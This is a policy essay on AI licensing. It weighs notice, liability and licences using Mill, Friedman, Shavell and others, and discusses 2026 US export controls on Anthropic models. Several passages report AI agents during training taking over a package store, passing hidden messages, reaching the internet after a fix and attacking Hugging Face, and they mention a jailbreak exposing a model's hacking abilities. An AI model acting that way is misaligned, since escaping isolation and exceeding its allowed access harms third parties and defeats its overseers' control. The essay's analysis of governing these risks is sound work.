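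The more applicants must prove to get a licence, the more safe runs the government is likely to refuse, and its case for licensing has to justify those refusals. Suppose 100 developers each apply to license one run, and two of the runs would be dangerous. Under a moderate standard, the licensing office refuses five safe runs and one dangerous run. Under a very strict standard, it refuses 50 safe runs and both dangerous ones. The strict standard therefore blocks 45 more safe runs to stop one more dangerous run. If each mistaken refusal costs $1 billion, the strict standard is worthwhile only if that additional dangerous run would cause an expected loss of more than $45 billion.

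### Precaution and permission by default

Putting the burden on applicants is one form of the precautionary principle. In 1998, a conference of scientists and activists at Wingspread, Wisconsin, gave the principle its best-known wording. They held that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect. This version is moderate, since governments routinely act on incomplete evidence. The stronger version forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

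In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Adam Thierer rejects the stronger version as a general rule for AI, complaining that it treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". He would permit experiments by default and rely mainly on flexible standards and existing legal remedies when something goes wrong. His main reason is that engineers learn from failure. If the law stops them from trying things, they never discover which designs break or how to fix them, and the public loses inventions that nobody can count because they were never made. Thierer adds that precautionary rules can miss real dangers, since officials can guard only against problems they have thought of.

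Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution creates risks too. If a licensing requirement delays a model that would have found a treatment, patients may die because of the delay. A strong precautionary principle would then seem to forbid the licensing requirement as well as the training run.

Thierer accepts the most extreme controls when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life, which brings him closer to supporters of licensing than his slogans suggest. He puts autonomous weapons in this group and compares them with other weapons that governments have long restricted. Because he joins the conditions with "or", a sufficiently catastrophic harm might qualify even if it were not immediate. But he insists that people who want controls prove the risk with a proper cost-benefit analysis.

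The dispute is therefore partly about which AI projects belong in the exception. Thierer wrote in 2022 that most AI failures would be mundane. That is still a good argument against licensing ordinary software or small training runs, but a weaker one against licensing the training of a model that can break into a hardened network for $168.

His point about learning from failure also depends on people being able to correct their mistakes in time. OpenAI had a chance to do this before the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 July it found that agents had taken over the package store. It took the store offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and withdrew the shared password from new work. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found a new way to pass messages and were reaching the public internet again.

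## Show why notice, liability or later checks would not be enough

A serious danger justifies some kind of rule, but not a licence if a milder rule (what lawyers call a less restrictive means) would work about as well. For training runs, the milder options are notice to the state, liability for damage, and inspection once work has started. A government that wants to require a licence has to explain why these options, even combined, would leave too much of the danger. Most licensing proposals are weakest here, because evidence that AI can do great harm doesn't show that preventing it requires making developers wait for permission.

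### Mill's poison register

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill asks how the state can make it harder to buy poison for a murder without obstructing people who need it for something else. If poison had no other use, the state could ban it. Since it has many, Mill compares three milder measures. A warning label takes away no liberty, because no buyer wants to be ignorant of what the bottle contains. Requiring every buyer to bring a doctor's certificate would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get for legitimate purposes. Mill prefers a register, in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the product and quantity sold, and the buyer's stated reason. Buyers without a prescription might also have to bring a witness.

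This rule takes a few minutes of an honest buyer's time and creates evidence against a murderer. The register therefore protects people if the person who might do harm is the one who signs it, and if fear of detection would stop them.

A register of training runs does not fit this pattern well, because the developer who signs it usually means no harm. The danger comes from accidents, which evidence does not deter, and from thieves and users, who never sign the register. Mill's register is closer to a rule requiring cloud companies to record who rents thousands of chips, or developers to record who gets access to a model without safeguards. The case for registering training runs must therefore depend on what officials could do with the information before anything went wrong.

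Mill accepted licences for pubs but rejected requiring a doctor's certificate to buy poison. One difference is that a pub licence requires only the publican to get permission, whereas the certificate would have burdened every customer. A licence for a few frontier developers is like the pub licence in this respect, so opponents cannot simply cite the poison example against it.

### Friedman's three measures

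In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) argued that registration, certification and licensing each need their own justification. Certification falls between the other two in strictness, because the state vouches for some practitioners but lets the others work too. In most American states at the time, anyone could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed a test could call themselves certified public accountants.

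Friedman saw three possible grounds for registration. It can help the police, as a list of gun shops might, help the state collect taxes, and protect customers in trades where theft or fraud is easy, for example by making taxis display a number that a robbed passenger can remember. In each case, he thought people still had to weigh the benefits against the drawbacks. One drawback was that registration moved society towards a system in which everyone "has to inform authorities what he plans to do before he does it". Giving notice of a training run fits that description, but the objection is weaker when only ten companies have to do it.

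He found certification harder to justify, because private bodies can usually provide it. If AI models were certified, a hospital could insist on a certified model while a hobbyist could still use any model. But certification helps only people who choose a product, and someone killed in an AI-assisted attack may never have chosen one.

Friedman recognised this problem. The best argument he found for licensing doctors was that an incompetent one might start an epidemic and harm people who were never the doctor's patients. Even so, he could hardly think of a case in which licensing was better than certification. Certification does answer the paternalistic argument that patients choose badly, because it gives them the information they lack. But his conclusion does not follow in the epidemic case, because a certificate does not protect the neighbours of a patient who knowingly chooses an uncertified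 doctor. Friedman's principles therefore allow a training licence that protects third parties, but not one that guarantees customers a good chatbot.

Friedman also warned that the people who press hardest for licensing are usually already in the trade and gain when fewer competitors can enter. He quoted the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn's finding that three-quarters of American licensing boards consisted entirely of licensed practitioners. Many doctors fled Germany and Austria after Hitler came to power in 1933, yet the United States admitted no more foreign-trained doctors to practice in the next five years than in the previous five. Friedman attributed this to stricter requirements for foreigners. Leading AI companies have a similar motive, and OpenAI supported licences in 2023, when it was ahead of its rivals. Legislators should not treat its support as independent evidence for licensing,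 although that support doesn't make the argument for licensing wrong.

### LaFollette's test of competence

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette (1980), in *Licensing Parents*, asked why it is reasonable to license drivers, doctors and lawyers. He used his answer to argue for licensing parents, which few people accept, but his criteria are useful without that conclusion:

- The activity can harm other people.
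- Doing it safely takes competence.
- The state has a moderately reliable way to find out who is competent.

If an activity meets only the first two criteria, licensing it would be desirable in theory, but the state should wait until it has a good enough test. LaFollette adds that if a test in use proves bad enough, the state should stop licensing the activity until it finds a better one.

LaFollette wants the test to be extremely accurate if an activity can do only a little harm and the rule is a heavy burden, but accepts a much less reliable test if the harm could be enormous and the burden is light. A two-week delay for a security check could therefore rest on weaker evidence than an indefinite refusal that might close a company.

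One of LaFollette's own examples shows how little a good predictor can achieve. Researchers at a Nashville hospital used a short questionnaire to pick out 20 per cent of the people they interviewed as high-risk. A year later, serious breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as among the rest. Take the middle figure, 4.5, and let r be the rate among the rest. The share of all breakdowns that occurred in the high-risk group is then

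(0.2 × 4.5r) ÷ (0.2 × 4.5r + 0.8 × r) = 0.9 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 53 per cent

So a licensing office that refused the whole high-risk group would still miss almost half of the cases. If 5 per cent of all families had a breakdown, about 13 per cent of the high-risk group would have one, and the office would refuse six or seven harmless parents for every harmful one. The same arithmetic applies to signs of danger in a training run, such as its size, so a sign that makes danger 4.5 times as likely is a good reason to inspect a run but not to forbid it.

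Before a training run starts, officials can check a developer's security and isolation, but nobody has even a moderately reliable way to test a model that doesn't exist yet. LaFollette's criteria therefore give much stronger support to a licence based on the developer's precautions than to one based on predictions about the model.

His examples also suggest a milder licence. A driver takes one test and can then make any number of journeys. A government could likewise license a developer for two years and require only notice of each run. Anyone who wants a separate licence for every run has to explain why a developer licence with notice would not be enough.

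### Shavell on liability and regulation

Even without a special rule, people harmed by an AI system can sue. The prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to be careful, and the state does not have to decide in advance what precautions to require. Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation would better control a risk: who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for all the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

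One argument for liability is that a frontier developer knows its own models much better than any official does, so it can choose better precautions. But OpenAI did not know in July 2026 that its agents were attacking another company, and security agencies may know more than developers about foreign spies. Registration would also give officials some of the knowledge they lack.

Ability to pay strongly favours regulation. Take Dean Ball's example of a company worth $800 billion whose model helps someone do $5 trillion of damage. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and cuts the chance of this disaster by one in 10,000. Society gains

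$5 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $500 million

The company can't lose more than it is worth, so the precaution saves it at most

$800 billion ÷ 10,000 = $80 million

A company that cared only about money would not spend $100 million on a precaution that cut its expected liability by $80 million, although the precaution is worth $500 million to society as a whole. A start-up worth $2 billion would save only $200,000 from the same precaution. The state could require insurance, but insurers would be unlikely to cover damage this large. Liability works much better for smaller accidents, which a large developer can pay for in full.

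The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit also favours regulation. If a criminal uses stolen weights, victims may never learn which model helped, and the developer can blame the thief. If victims had only an even chance of winning, the precaution would save the larger company $40 million instead of $80 million.

Liability costs less to administer than licensing, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a licensing office has to examine every run, including the safe ones. This is a fairly weak reason to prefer liability if there are only a few dozen runs a year, each costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but it could be decisive if there are thousands of small runs.

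For frontier developers, the two factors that favour regulation seem the most important. Shavell concluded that the state should directly constrain some activities, especially those that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), explains that neither liability nor regulation works perfectly alone, because regulators know too little about the risk and companies may avoid paying for the harm they cause. Using both is generally better, so a licence should not free a developer from liability.

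These arguments show that liability alone is not enough to prevent a catastrophe, but not that a licence is necessary. Regulators can also set safety standards and carry out inspections without requiring developers to get permission before they start.

### Acting before or during training

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an influential early case for regulating before harm occurs. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected, that developers can't reliably prevent people from misusing a widely used model, and that models can spread quickly, after which people can get around the safeguards. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement of those standards, possibly by "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI".

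Unexpected abilities are a reason to test a model once it exists, and misuse by customers is a reason to control its release. The best reason to act earlier is that models can spread quickly, since a thief can copy the weights before any official has tested them. Supporters of a licence to train also point to use inside the company and to harm during training or testing.

No fine or other remedy can undo a theft of model weights, so good security has to be in place before the weights are worth stealing. The state could set a security standard for this and inspect each data centre once a year. Licensing each run would add something only if security changed a great deal from run to run or if annual inspections would find weaknesses too late.

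A rule that applies at first internal use can deal with dangerous use inside the company if training clearly ends before use begins. But a company may use copies of a model for its own research while the model is still training. In that case, the state would have to either define internal use to include those copies or regulate the training.

OpenAI's agents reached the internet during training runs in May 2026, so preventing harm during training requires isolation that works from the first day a model can run commands. Officials could check the isolation just before that stage begins, without delaying the earlier stage, in which the model only predicts text.

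The state could check training runs in advance without licensing them, by requiring developers to give notice and then wait a fixed period. American law has treated large mergers this way since the 1970s. The companies notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If the government does nothing, they can then merge. An agency that wants to block the merger has to go to court.

Suppose an AI office needs 15 days to read a developer's plan and then 20 days to inspect its data centre. If the developer must give 45 days' notice, the office has ten days left to order changes before the run begins. If the developer may start on the day it files, the office finishes its checks on day 35, when a 52-day run would be two-thirds complete. By then, a thief or a badly isolated agent might already have done damage.

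The important difference between this scheme and a licence is what happens if officials miss the deadline. With notice and a wait, the run starts without their approval. With a licence, it doesn't start. Say the office fails to examine 10 out of 100 runs in time, and one run in 100 is dangerous. The waiting scheme then lets through an expected 0.1 dangerous runs. A licence stops them but also delays the other runs in the backlog. If ten delays cost $100 million each, the licence is better only if a dangerous run would cause an expected loss of more than

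$1 billion ÷ 0.1 = $10 billion

A government that expects a catastrophe could argue that the loss would be much greater. But it should also consider hiring more inspectors, which might clear the backlog for far less than $1 billion.

### Missing tests and neglected registers

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns that licensing may be infeasible. It would need a dedicated agency, clear rules about who must apply, and testing standards, which would take months or years to establish.

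Engineers can base crash tests on the accidents that cars really have, but a general-purpose model has no typical use to base a test on, since the same model may draft a contract and then write software for a pump. Developers also update models often, and officials would have to decide which updates need a new licence. In 2018 the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard application for a new drug, and a frontier model could be out of date after a review that long. The FDA has begun to approve some planned changes to AI medical devices in advance. Doing the same for general-purpose models would help with routine updates but not with unexpected abilities.

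This objection is now weaker for hacking than for misalignment. The British government's simulated networks provide a demanding test of hacking ability, and an office that licensed releases could use them today. But METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from misalignment.

Stanford HAI adds that many of these problems also affect registration, disclosure and audits. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to record their results in a federal database. The journal *Science* reported in 2020 that almost 55 per cent of a sample of trials broke the reporting rules. Late reports could bring fines of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anyone. When a 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish lists of the AI they used, at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so.

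A register prevents no harm if nobody checks the filings, so it can't then count as a less restrictive means of preventing harm. Opponents of licensing therefore can't assume a perfect register, and supporters shouldn't compare a well-run licence with a neglected register. The government should compare how much safety each scheme would provide with the same staff and the same willingness to punish.

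### Market power and resilience

A licence can also do harm even if it works as intended. Stanford HAI warns that licensing could burden developers who have fewer resources, delay useful safety research and strengthen a few rich companies. In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They expected falling costs to soon let people who ignored the law train capable models. They also expected the licensed companies to gain power and many products to share the same flaws.

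Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening the things that attackers would target. Fixing flaws in a hospital's software protects it against attacks that use a licensed model, a stolen one or one trained abroad. A licence offers no direct protection against a foreign developer, so resilience is a serious alternative, and a government should ask how much safety it would gain by spending the same money on resilience.

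They are partly right about how models spread. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the best models in the British hacking tests, so a licence covering only the leading companies might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only months. But defenders could use those months to repair systems that they might otherwise repair too late. The two policies compete for money and staff, but a government can adopt both.

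The objection that licensing would concentrate market power is stronger at lower thresholds. Few organisations can afford a run at California's threshold, so a licence at that level would add little to the concentration that training costs already cause. A licence required at a tenth of that threshold or less could exclude universities and start-ups that would otherwise compete.

### How well compute thresholds fit the danger

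Compute thresholds can miss dangerous models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at programming and mathematics but was almost certainly below the threshold. Within months its successor o3-mini, which was probably below it too, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. These models also do better when they use more computation on each question, and a training threshold does not count that computation.

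Rules based on cost have the same weakness. SB 1047 would also have exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that this figure would have been more or less obsolete by January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1, then among the best reasoning models. That base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

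6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's model used a third of the training compute set as the European threshold and about half as much as the first large Apertus model, but it was far better than Apertus at mathematics and programming. A threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ operations would have covered the Swiss universities that built Apertus but missed DeepSeek.

Thresholds can also cover too many models. Suppose that eight of the 81 models forecast to be above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 are advanced enough to deserve close attention and the other 73 are not. If a notice costs a developer $20,000 and waiting for a licence costs $20 million, the unnecessary burden is

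- 73 × $20,000 = $1.46 million for a register
- 73 × $20 million = $1.46 billion for a licence

A compute threshold can therefore be accurate enough for a register but far too crude for a licence. This is LaFollette's point about reliability, applied to compute.

Companies may also design their products to stay below a limit. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made a slower chip for Chinese customers. A developer could likewise stop a run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Officials might welcome this if it made the model less dangerous, but not if the developer made up for the shorter run with a method that the law didn't count.

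The counting rules are getting harder to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to produce artificial training data, or work that a developer had to repeat after a run failed. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, the law must also define when training ends. When legislators first proposed thresholds, people expected the initial long run to use roughly 99 per cent of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers thought later stages used 10 to 20 per cent of the total.

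Winter and Bullock would let an agency define frontier models, because it can revise a definition faster than a legislature can pass a new law. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this will be enough, since training compute may become a worse guide to danger however often officials adjust the compute threshold. In the meantime, officials can still use a threshold to decide which runs to look at first. They need better evidence to stop a run, such as an inspection of the developer's security or tests of its previous model.

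### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the duties on the company, for example by covering any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computation. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. A rule about companies could also cover dangers that aren't tied to a single model, such as the theft of a new training method or sabotage by an employee. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict the duties should be, so a government could adopt their approach with either a register or a licence.

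The DeepSeek example gives some support to the proposal to regulate companies by their yearly spending. The $6 million covered one final run, not the staff and earlier experiments, so yearly spending is harder to understate than the cost of a run. But a spending rule would miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model. Officials also can't tell from a list of companies what any of them is about to train.

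A government could combine the two approaches by requiring companies that spend above a set amount to meet security and isolation standards, and requiring all developers to announce runs above a compute threshold. Small developers would only have to give notice of such runs. This would suit a two-year licence, because officials would judge the company's precautions when it applied and use the notices to decide when to visit.

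### Building capacity before restricting

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on becoming able to regulate well later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They think governments predict technology badly and find it hard to abandon a scheme once it exists. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping. Personal computers made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock oppose a licensing scheme that would let companies develop only systems already proven safe.

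They view notice much more favourably. They estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They would add audits, protection for employees who report dangers, government testing of models, better security against theft, and higher pay for technical staff. They think a measure is worth funding even if it has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing, because a transformation as large as the Industrial Revolution may be only years away.

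This is a good argument against a licence that would start before anyone could run it properly. An office with four engineers and 80 applications would either approve them all or delay them all. It is a weaker argument against passing a licensing law that takes effect later, since Winter and Bullock say that institutions take years to build. They also accept that strict regulation could become necessary if transformative AI were imminent and grave dangers were appearing. They wrote in April 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and a model's break-in to Britain's hardest test network.

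They support "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated event occurs, and this suggests a compromise. A law could require notice immediately, and a licence only after a model had broken into a well-defended network without help and the licensing office had enough staff to decide within 30 days. The British tests have arguably met the hacking condition, although no security team was defending the network. The staffing condition would give the government a reason to hire and protect developers from an office that was not ready. But officials could delay the licensing requirement by failing to recruit, so the law would need to set a date by which the office had to be working.

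### When notice is enough and when a licence is necessary

Notice is enough for a class of training runs if everything in the middle column of this table is true. A licence for each run is necessary only if everything in the right-hand column is true. In many cases neither column will be entirely true, and the best rule will be milder than a licence for each run, such as notice with a fixed wait, security standards with inspections, or a licence that a company renews every two years.

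| Question | Notice is enough if | A licence for each run is necessary if |
|---|---|---|
| Can officials act in time? | They can read the notice, inspect and stop the run before serious harm occurs | Harm could occur first, even with a fixed wait and regular inspections |
| Would liability work? | The developer could pay for the likely damage, and victims could trace it | The damage could exceed what the company is worth, or victims could not find out who was responsible |
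| Can officials judge the run? | They mainly need to know that it is happening | They have a moderately reliable test that they can apply before it starts |
| Does the rule cover the right runs? | It covers most dangerous runs, even if it also covers many harmless ones | It covers most dangerous runs and makes few harmless ones wait |
| Would a licence for the company do? | The company's precautions need no approval in advance | Precautions or dangers differ so much between runs that officials must judge each one |
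| Which mistake is worse? | Delaying safe runs would cost more than letting an unexamined run start | Letting an unexamined run start would cost more than delaying safe ones |
| Is the office ready? | It checks filings and punishes false ones | It can also decide every application by a deadline |
| What about other developers? | Officials can use the information even if some runs take place abroad | The delay gives defenders useful time before unlicensed developers catch up |

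## Limit the power that a licence gives to officials

A government that shows why milder rules would fail has justified making developers wait for permission, but it must also justify the power it gives to the officials who decide. In the 1880s, San Francisco required anyone who ran a laundry in a wooden building to get the consent of the city's supervisors. The rule had a sensible purpose, since laundries used fires and most of the city's buildings were wooden, but it set no criteria for giving consent. The supervisors refused Yick Wo and about 200 other Chinese applicants, and let some 80 people who were not Chinese carry on in similar buildings. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court ruled for Yick Wo, objecting both to the supervisors' "naked and arbitrary power" and to how they had used it.

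The risk of misuse is a cost of licensing, on top of the delay and expense that even an honest office causes. If D is the expected harm from misuse, the comparison of benefit and cost becomes

B > C + D

The invented licence does 120 units of good and costs 100. If there is a 10 per cent chance that officials use it to do 300 units of harm, perhaps by protecting a favoured company from competition, D is 30 and the licence fails. If safeguards halve the chance of misuse, D falls to 15 and the licence passes, as long as the safeguards cost less than 5. A register adds much less to D, because an official who dislikes a developer can't stop a training run by ignoring its registration form.

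### Power over developers and power over the public

Pettit counts people as free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. On his view, an official who can refuse a licence without giving reasons dominates developers even if she approves every application. The company whose billion-dollar run loses $67 million for each week of delay would lose about $290 million if an official held up its application for a month. It would save money by giving in to any demand that cost less than that, such as dropping a lawsuit or making its model's answers about the president more favourable. The official may never have to make the demand, because the company can guess what she wants. A court that reviewed only refusals would find nothing wrong, since she would not have refused anyone.

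Developers can dominate the public in the same way. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its agents, and customers of the companies and hospitals that a stronger model might attack have no say either. A developer's own customers can buy from someone else if they distrust it, but other people can't opt out of the risk. Abolishing the licensing office would free developers from the official's power but leave these people exposed to the same risk.

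Pettit's view therefore supports giving officials enough power to stop a dangerous run, but none to stop a run for other reasons. The judges who check the officials have power too, but a judge who can only overturn a decision has much less than an official who writes the criteria, applies them and hears the appeal.

### The executive order and the export controls

In 2026, officials in the United States gained much of this power without a licensing law. In a contract dispute, the Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he would declare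 it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the limits. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

Anthropic could still release its models, so this was not licensing. But it gave people a reason to doubt the government's motives the next time it acted against the company.

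On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model in development counted as a "covered frontier model", and could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted, after a classified test of their hacking ability.

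The executive order's section on this framework stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of models. Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the order gave the government no power to stop a launch. But the disclaimer covered only that section. Other clauses left the agencies' existing powers intact and gave nobody a right to enforce the order in court. The disclaimer would therefore not help a developer if an agency found a power to stop releases in an older law.

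Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, a person close to the company told the Miami Herald. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an export licence before any foreign person could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

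According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood the concern to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one in Fable 5.

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the Commerce Department often sends these letters privately about sales of chip technology to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential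 to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is odd because the order also covered Canadians.

It is also doubtful that someone abroad who sends a model a question and reads the answer has received an export. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the opposite reading "a considerable stretch". But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible, because a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon.

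### Informal approval

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented. Fable 5 remained unavailable, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an approved list, while reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. It said the government had asked for this, and it had told the government who the partners were. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July, according to a news report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

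Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after a 19-day absence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for research. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Outsiders can't tell how voluntary Anthropic's promises were, because it made them while officials were deciding whether its best product could return. It had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years and might have promised all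 this anyway.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who could read it. In early December, Hashim and colleagues described the approval process as informal but still running, and Congress had not passed the MONITOR Act, which would put the process into law.

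### The charge of licensing without law

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system that Congress never explicitly authorised. He worries that secrecy would allow officials to let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and keep it from the Democrats, or to hold back one company's model while its competitor's went on sale. He has no evidence that either has happened, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he objects that nobody outside the government could find out.

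Lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, call the administration's approach "haphazard at best" and unconstitutional at worst (Noble and McSherry 2026, *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*). EFF also criticises the export controls on the principle that code is speech, which it helped to establish in the encryption cases of the 1990s. That argument is weaker for Fable 5 than it was for Bernstein's encryption program, because Anthropic never published the model's code or weights. Users who wanted the model's answers have a better free speech claim, but no higher court has ruled on it.

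*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) suggests that courts should not simply accept the argument, which the administration could make, that OpenAI agreed to its request. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done in response. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court held that it was running a system of informal censorship. OpenAI received its request within two weeks of seeing Anthropic lose its newest products overnight. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues had already warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers who stayed out of the voluntary framework might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.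 "De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government treated these two companies in June and July. Because the framework is secret, it is harder to say how well the term fits what came later.

### The security case for acting quickly

The administration says it had to act at once. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Former White House adviser David Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon.

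If that was true, speed and some secrecy were reasonable. The public consultation that normally precedes a new federal rule can take months, while attackers need only hours. Publishing the technique would also have shown attackers how to use it. If the government could never act before a hearing, the public would be unprotected whenever a developer was slow to admit a mistake.

Anthropic disputes the facts. It tested the Amazon technique on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the demonstration attack that came with one of the flaws. Anthropic has a stake in the result, but anyone with access to Amazon's report and the other models could have repeated the comparison, probably in a day or two. An independent reviewer could therefore have learned by mid-June whether Fable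 5 gave attackers anything new.

The Commerce Department made the decision alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control office, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). The need for speed can explain why Commerce acted on a Friday evening without a hearing, but not why Anthropic had no independent hearing in the following 18 days.

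### What the courts decided

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the export controls. Commerce lifted them a week later, apparently before any judge had ruled on whether they were lawful. Lifting an order doesn't always end a lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his case after the government took him off its No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on. But Congress has exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's decision as arbitrary, so a challenger would have to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

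Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's actions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She also held that the government had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, by giving Anthropic no notice of the case against it and no chance to reply.

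The evidence she described shows why a hearing matters. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum. The Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector explained in written declarations that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this in court. An exchange of letters in February could have corrected the mistake.

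Anthropic had also challenged a separate designation, made under a different statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington. That court rejected the challenge by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November.

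Neither ruling decides whether the government may make a developer wait before training or releasing a model. The Pentagon was acting as a customer, and customers may choose their suppliers. But the result depended heavily on the court. In April, while the country was at war, the Washington judges had refused to suspend the designation and described Anthropic's possible losses as "relatively contained". A right to go to court is a weak safeguard if judges defer to almost anything that officials call national security.

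### When a developer is entitled to proceed

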